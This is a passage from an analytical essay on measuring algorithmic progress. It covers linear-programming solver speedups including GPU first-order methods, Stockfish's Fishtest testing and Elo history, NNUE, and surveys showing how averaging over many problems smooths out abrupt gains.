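Leaving out the unfinished problems gives a firmer number, but it covers only problems that were already solvable in 2001 and so misses the largest gains. For example, no solver could handle one linear program with 29 million variables when researchers published it in 2008. CPLEX solved it in 139 days in 2009, and about ten years later newer code on a larger machine took 16.5 hours. That is a 200-fold speedup from 2009, but there is no finite speedup from 2008 because no solver could solve the problem then.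 The same difficulty arose with image classifiers at the highest accuracy thresholds.

Koch and colleagues also struggled to get the old programs to run. The 32-bit versions failed on one of their newer systems. They describe twenty years as a borderline span for such a comparison. Bixby could easily go back sixteen years because he had the source code.

### Linear programming slowed down, then moved to graphics chips

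The ninefold gain for linear programming is small by the standards of earlier years. Bixby reports that CPLEX's linear programming code became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004 through better algorithms, while computers became 1,600 times faster. For one production-planning problem, the running time on a single computer fell from 29.8 days with the 1988 version to 59 seconds with the 2003 version. He adds that the standard algorithms have hardly improved since 2004. A doubling every 16 months had given way to near stagnation, which is a large slope break in the downward direction. (In 2020, Bixby wrote that linear programming algorithms had become five million times faster in the same period, but that figure is the product of the algorithm and hardware gains.)

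At the same time, individual processor cores stopped getting much faster, and manufacturers added more of them instead. The simplex method, the oldest algorithm for linear programs, is very hard to divide among many cores. GPUs, which have thousands of small cores, seemed even less suitable because they work best on dense tables of numbers, and the tables solvers use are almost entirely zeros. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs.

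That has changed with solvers based on a different type of algorithm, called a first-order method. Suppose the task is to minimise c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, where A is the table of coefficients. In a basic version of the method, the solver keeps a trial answer x and a price y for each limit, and repeats two steps:

x_new = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy)),

y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x)).

The constants τ and σ set the step sizes. The first update moves x towards a lower sum of the objective and the current penalties, and the update to y changes the penalty on any constraint that x violates. Nearly all the computation is multiplication by A, which a GPU can spread across its cores. The simplex method needs far fewer steps, but each involves solving a system of equations.

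*cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a GPU solver of this kind and compares five of its own releases. Version 0.4.0 was 2.8 to 3.7 times as fast as version 0.1.0, and it solved more problems at the stricter of two accuracy settings. The updates in between were of very different types:

- **A presolver**, which simplifies each problem before the main algorithm starts.
- **CUDA Graphs**, an NVIDIA feature that reduces the delay in starting each small task on the GPU.
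- **A newer multiplication routine** from NVIDIA's cuSPARSE library.
- **Better step sizes and scaling**, which change the algorithm itself.

CUDA Graphs and the cuSPARSE routine are the same kind of tool as cuDNN. Because releases are dated and the test problems stay the same, the developers can measure each update's effect directly, much as NanoGPT entrants do. The total gain of 2.8- to 3.7-fold is smaller than the jump from CPLEX 2.1 to 3.0, though the solver is still young.

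A GPU solver is harder to compare with the older series. Bixby could hold the hardware fixed because every version of CPLEX ran on the same processor. CPLEX 1.2 cannot use a GPU, and a first-order method would lose much of its advantage without one. Any speedup from switching between the two solvers would come from both the chip and the algorithm, so an analyst would have to compare the solvers by cost instead.

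First-order methods also stop at an approximate answer. Mixed-integer solvers usually need an exact corner of the feasible region to restart quickly each time they split the problem. Converting an approximate answer into such a corner is largely a simplex computation, which still runs one step at a time. GPUs may therefore speed up large linear programs well before they help much with mixed-integer ones.

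## Computer chess after shared testing, and surveys of many algorithms

A few developers at rival companies made most of the gains in integer programming, but a much larger group works on the chess program Stockfish. Since early 2013, volunteers have tested proposed changes to it on Fishtest, a shared network of donated computers. Fishtest speeds up research directly, so it is a good place to look for the slope break that better tools are supposed to cause. Stockfish gained 216 rating points in its first year with Fishtest, after five months of no progress. But the top rating among all chess programs, which was held by Stockfish's rivals until 2016, rose by 40 to 50 points a year both before and after Fishtest arrived.

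### How Fishtest accepts or rejects a change

Chess programs get Elo ratings from their results against each other. If one program's rating is d points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a one-point lead gives 50.14%. Fishtest tests for changes worth only a point or two, so it needs a huge number of games.

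It saves games with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Let t be the average gain per game divided by the standard deviation of a game's result. The test compares a value t₀, too small to be worth having, with a worthwhile value t₁. In the random-walk approximation that Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes, the log-likelihood ratio after N games is roughly

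LLR ≈ N × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2).

Fishtest accepts the change if this ratio reaches 2.94 and rejects it if it falls to −2.94. Because e^2.94 is about 19, the chance of a wrong decision is about 5% at either t₀ or t₁. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change has to pass one test with fast games and then another with slower games.

The forum thread *Stockfish* lists a change from May 2025 that passed the fast test after 31,648 games. In the slow test, t₀ was 0.00144, and t₁ and the measured t were both 0.00720. After 177,720 games the ratio was 177,720 × 0.00576 × 0.00288 = 2.95, so the change passed, with an estimated gain of 1.18 Elo. With these settings, a worthless change has a 5% chance of passing the fast test and about a 1.2% chance of passing the slow one, so its chance of passing both is roughly 1 in 1,700.

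Fishtest also counts games in pairs, with each version playing both colours from the same opening, so that an opening that favours White helps both equally. In this example, pairing reduced the variance by 56%, so the test needed less than half as many games. Even so, at about two minutes a game, the slow test would have taken one processor core eight months.

Large gains take far fewer games to detect. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival program Komodo, tried the test on two versions of Komodo, one searching a half-move deeper than the other, and the test stopped after 273 games. Gary Linscott, who created Fishtest, replied in *sprt and margin of error* that its settings are meant for small improvements.

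### Stockfish's rating before and after 2013

The best measurements of Stockfish's progress hold the hardware and the time control fixed. In *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Hair tested 57 versions of Stockfish, taking roughly one per month up to December 2016 along with the official releases. All of them ran on the same type of processor, and each player had one minute per game plus a tenth of a second per move. Each version played 100 games against every other, which gave ratings with margins of error of 6 to 8 points.

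For earlier years, the table uses an older list that Hair posted in reply to Evans in *Crafty*. Its ratings come from games against many programs. The last row uses Hair's 2017 update of his own series.

| Period | Opponents | Gain (Elo) | Gain per year (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 to April 2010 | Many programs | 151 | About 300 |
| April 2010 to January 2012 | Many programs | 77 | 44 |
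| September 2012 to February 2013 | Other Stockfish versions | 0 | 0 |
| February 2013 to February 2014 | Other Stockfish versions | 216 | 216 |
| February 2014 to February 2015 | Other Stockfish versions | 84 | 84 |
| February 2015 to February 2016 | Other Stockfish versions | 80 | 80 |
| February 2016 to February 2017 | Other Stockfish versions | 90 | 90 |

The trend turns sharply in early 2013. Between the September 2012 release and the December development version, the developers had made the program 32 points weaker, probably without noticing. Fishtest is meant to prevent such mistakes.

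But the size of the acceleration depends on the baseline. Stockfish improved very quickly in its early years, averaging about 100 points a year from October 2009 to January 2012, not much less than its average of 118 a year from 2013 to 2017. The slower period from 2010 is probably a fairer baseline, because a young program has more obvious weaknesses to fix. But even that pace is uncertain. *The grand unified rating list 2013-05-12* (Lejeune, 2013) pooled games from several rating lists, and the same two versions are only 57 points apart in its results, compared with 77 in the older list.

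Hair's figures also overstate how much Stockfish gained against other programs. In Lejeune's list, Stockfish's September 2012 release was 90 points below Houdini 3, a leading program of the time. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* gives the yearly leaders on two public rating lists, CCRL and CEGT. Stockfish 8, from late 2016, was 139 points above Houdini 3 on CCRL and 242 above it on CEGT. Stockfish had therefore gained roughly 230 to 330 points relative to Houdini 3, compared with 462 in Hair's games between Stockfish versions.

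The faster pace may not have lasted either. Over the two years from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 10, the program gained 84 points on CCRL and 92 on CEGT, or 40 to 44 a year. Between April 2010 and September 2012, it had gained about 25 a year in Lejeune's list and 44 in the older list. Fishtest clearly coincided with a burst of progress, much like the one after MiniSat's 2005 release, but the evidence for a permanently faster pace is weak.

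### Was it the testing tool?

Fishtest brought Stockfish contributors and donated computing as well as a statistical method. Hair's blog page *Stockfish Progression* describes how Fishtest and the code-sharing site GitHub turned Stockfish into a public project. More than 900 developers and testers supplied ideas for over 15,000 tests and donated more than 600 years of processor time, about two weeks per test. We cannot separate the effects of the method, the contributors and the computing by comparing Stockfish before and after 2013. The sequential test is of little use for tiny improvements without a lot of computing, and people would have had less reason to donate computer time without a system that could use it.

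The largest yearly gain in Hair's series came in the first year, even though the testing network kept growing, so the amount of help does not seem to have set the pace of progress. The network had 1,130 testers and 162 developers by June 2018, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and by the release of Stockfish 16 in 2023, the Stockfish team reported that Fishtest could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores. A likely explanation for the early gain is that Stockfish had a backlog of easy improvements, including ideas that stronger rivals already used, and that reliable testing let developers find them quickly. After that, the additional computing may have gone into finding ever smaller gains. The Stockfish team still calls reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine", which is plausible even if adding more no longer speeds up progress.

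The strongest program of each year gives a rough idea of how the field as a whole changed. These are the average yearly gains on the two lists for programs running on a single processor.

| List | 2006 to 2012 | 2012 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| CCRL | 40 Elo a year | 40 Elo a year |
| CEGT | 44 Elo a year | 48 Elo a year |

Moving the split to the end of 2013 makes the later pace about 30% faster than the earlier one on both lists, because 2013 was a weak year for the leaders. With the more natural split, the pace hardly changes. Fishtest helped Stockfish catch up and take the lead, but it didn't visibly speed up progress at the frontier.

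Other programs are an imperfect comparison group because, as *Stockfish Progression* notes, successful ideas from Fishtest influenced them too. In the discussion of Hair's ratings, another forum member pointed out that Komodo and Houdini had improved almost as fast as Stockfish, and that good testing software had become available to everyone in the previous five years or so. The ratings therefore cannot rule out that better testing helped the whole field keep up a pace that would otherwise have slowed as improvements became harder to find.

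### A new evaluation method in 2020

On 6 August 2020, the Stockfish team added NNUE, a small "efficiently updatable neural network", to their chess program. A chess program searches through possible moves and estimates how good each resulting position is. Stockfish had made these estimates with rules that its developers wrote and tuned by hand, and the network took over many of them. A single move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update most of the previous calculation instead of redoing it.

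This change of algorithm produced a jump in ratings. On CEGT, the best single-processor rating rose by 125 points in 2020, about two and a half times the usual yearly gain. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a sharp rise that August in Stockfish's own tests, each based on 40,000 games. Another program, Komodo, also jumped. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) puts a version of Komodo with NNUE more than 100 points above the best version without it.

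After adopting NNUE, Stockfish improved at about its old pace. Stockfish 11, the last release before NNUE, was 50 points stronger than Stockfish 10, released 14 months earlier, a gain of about 43 points a year. In ratings by the hobby tester SCCT, Stockfish gained 113 points from version 12 in September 2020 to version 16 in June 2023, or 40 a year. NNUE therefore looks like a level break, a one-time jump in strength that left the rate of improvement about the same.

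The 2013 burst consisted of many small gains over about a year, while most of the NNUE gain came from one change. The two would still look much the same on a chart with one point per year. The 2013 burst was larger on Hair's scale. New neural networks also have to pass Fishtest's sequential tests, so the testing tool probably helped developers refine NNUE after they adopted it.

The CCRL list shows almost nothing unusual in 2020, although the break is obvious on CEGT. CCRL's best rating rose by 38 points, compared with 56 the year before. The two lists calculate ratings with different programs, and rebel13.nl reports Kaufman's suggestion that CCRL's program gives draws too much weight. Strong chess programs draw often, especially in slow games, which compresses the differences between them.

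### Six fields with mostly smooth progress

Data from many fields can help show whether abrupt changes like NNUE are common. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers SAT solving, game playing, factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace found that improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. In most of these fields, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware.

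Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, with perhaps half of that due to hardware. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year, where a stone is one step of handicap. But progress in Go was less smooth from year to year. In a yearly challenge against young human players, the handicap the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change over another three years.

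The clearest jump in Grace's chess data came in 2008, with the program Rybka 3. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* estimates the jump at four years of normal progress on the Swedish SSDF list. However, SSDF switched to faster computers at the same time, and Grace reports that the switch alone raised ratings by 120 points on average. On CCRL and CEGT, where the hardware stayed the same, the best rating rose by 87 and 107 points that year, equal to a little over two years of progress.

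Grace also looked for a burst of progress from open-source chess programs. Houdini's author credited two of them with much of its strength, but Grace saw no general progress after 2008 that open code could explain. That conclusion now looks too negative, because she compared old snapshots of the rating lists, and the people who ran CCRL had been changing their rating method. In rebel13.nl's figures, the best program gained 111 points on CCRL and 151 on CEGT between 2009 and 2012. This was close to the normal pace, so it doesn't suggest a burst either.

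### More than a hundred algorithm families

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found a much more uneven pattern. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each containing all exact methods for solving the same problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

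By this definition, the average family improved 1.44 times after its first algorithm. In the 1970s, 34% of the known families improved, but the share fell in later decades, even though researchers had better computers and software. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, that the easy improvements had run out, or that researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

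The improvements were rare but could be enormous. For example, one problem is to find the consecutive stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years, researchers had reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 they reduced it to n. For a million numbers, the three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of about 1,000,000, 50,000 and 20, which together equal about 40 doublings in speed. That averages one doubling a year over the forty years from 1977, but all of the improvement came in the first five years.

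For problems of this size, just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved more than elevenfold a year on average. The median family improved by 15% a year, and 30% of families improved faster than hardware did.

The method makes progress look more abrupt than it was. It doesn't count doubling a program's speed on every problem as an improvement, or spreading the same work across a GPU, so it would miss most of what a library or chip contributes. Sherry and Thompson also don't count a change from one exponential running time to another as effective progress. The worst case for SAT solvers is still exponential, so their measure would miss the large gains since Chaff.

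### How averaging hides the steps

Grace's smooth curves are compatible with Sherry and Thompson's large steps, because an average over many problems can be smooth even when progress on each one is not. Suppose each problem has a one-in-ten chance per year of a breakthrough worth ten doublings of speed, and makes no other progress. The average gain is then one doubling a year. If breakthroughs on different problems are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly gain, averaged over M problems, is 10 × √(0.1 × 0.9/M) = 3/√M doublings.

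| Problems in the average | Average yearly gain (doublings) | Standard deviation of yearly gain (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.09 |

With one problem, a chart would show long flat stretches and sudden jumps. With a thousand, it would be almost a straight line.

In Grace's SAT data, the average time needed for the industrial and handcrafted problems fell by 35% between competitions two years apart. Times for individual problems fell by anywhere from almost nothing to almost 100%, and a few rose. In older records she cites, solvers failed to solve one problem within 3,000 seconds in 1998 but solved it in 2.9 seconds in 2001, though part of that thousandfold gain may have come from faster computers.

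Averaging hides steps that happen at different times, but not a step shared by every problem. If a tool speeds up every problem tenfold in the same year, the average also rises tenfold, and the jump is easier to see because other fluctuations largely cancel out. CPLEX 6.5 stood out in this way across hundreds of integer programs. But if a tool solves five problems out of a hundred a thousand times faster and does nothing for the rest, the geometric average rises only 1.4-fold. In the example above, an analyst could easily mistake that for a slightly better year than usual. Perplexity has the same weakness because it averages over every token in a text. A tool that greatly improved predictions for a small share of tokens would barely change it.
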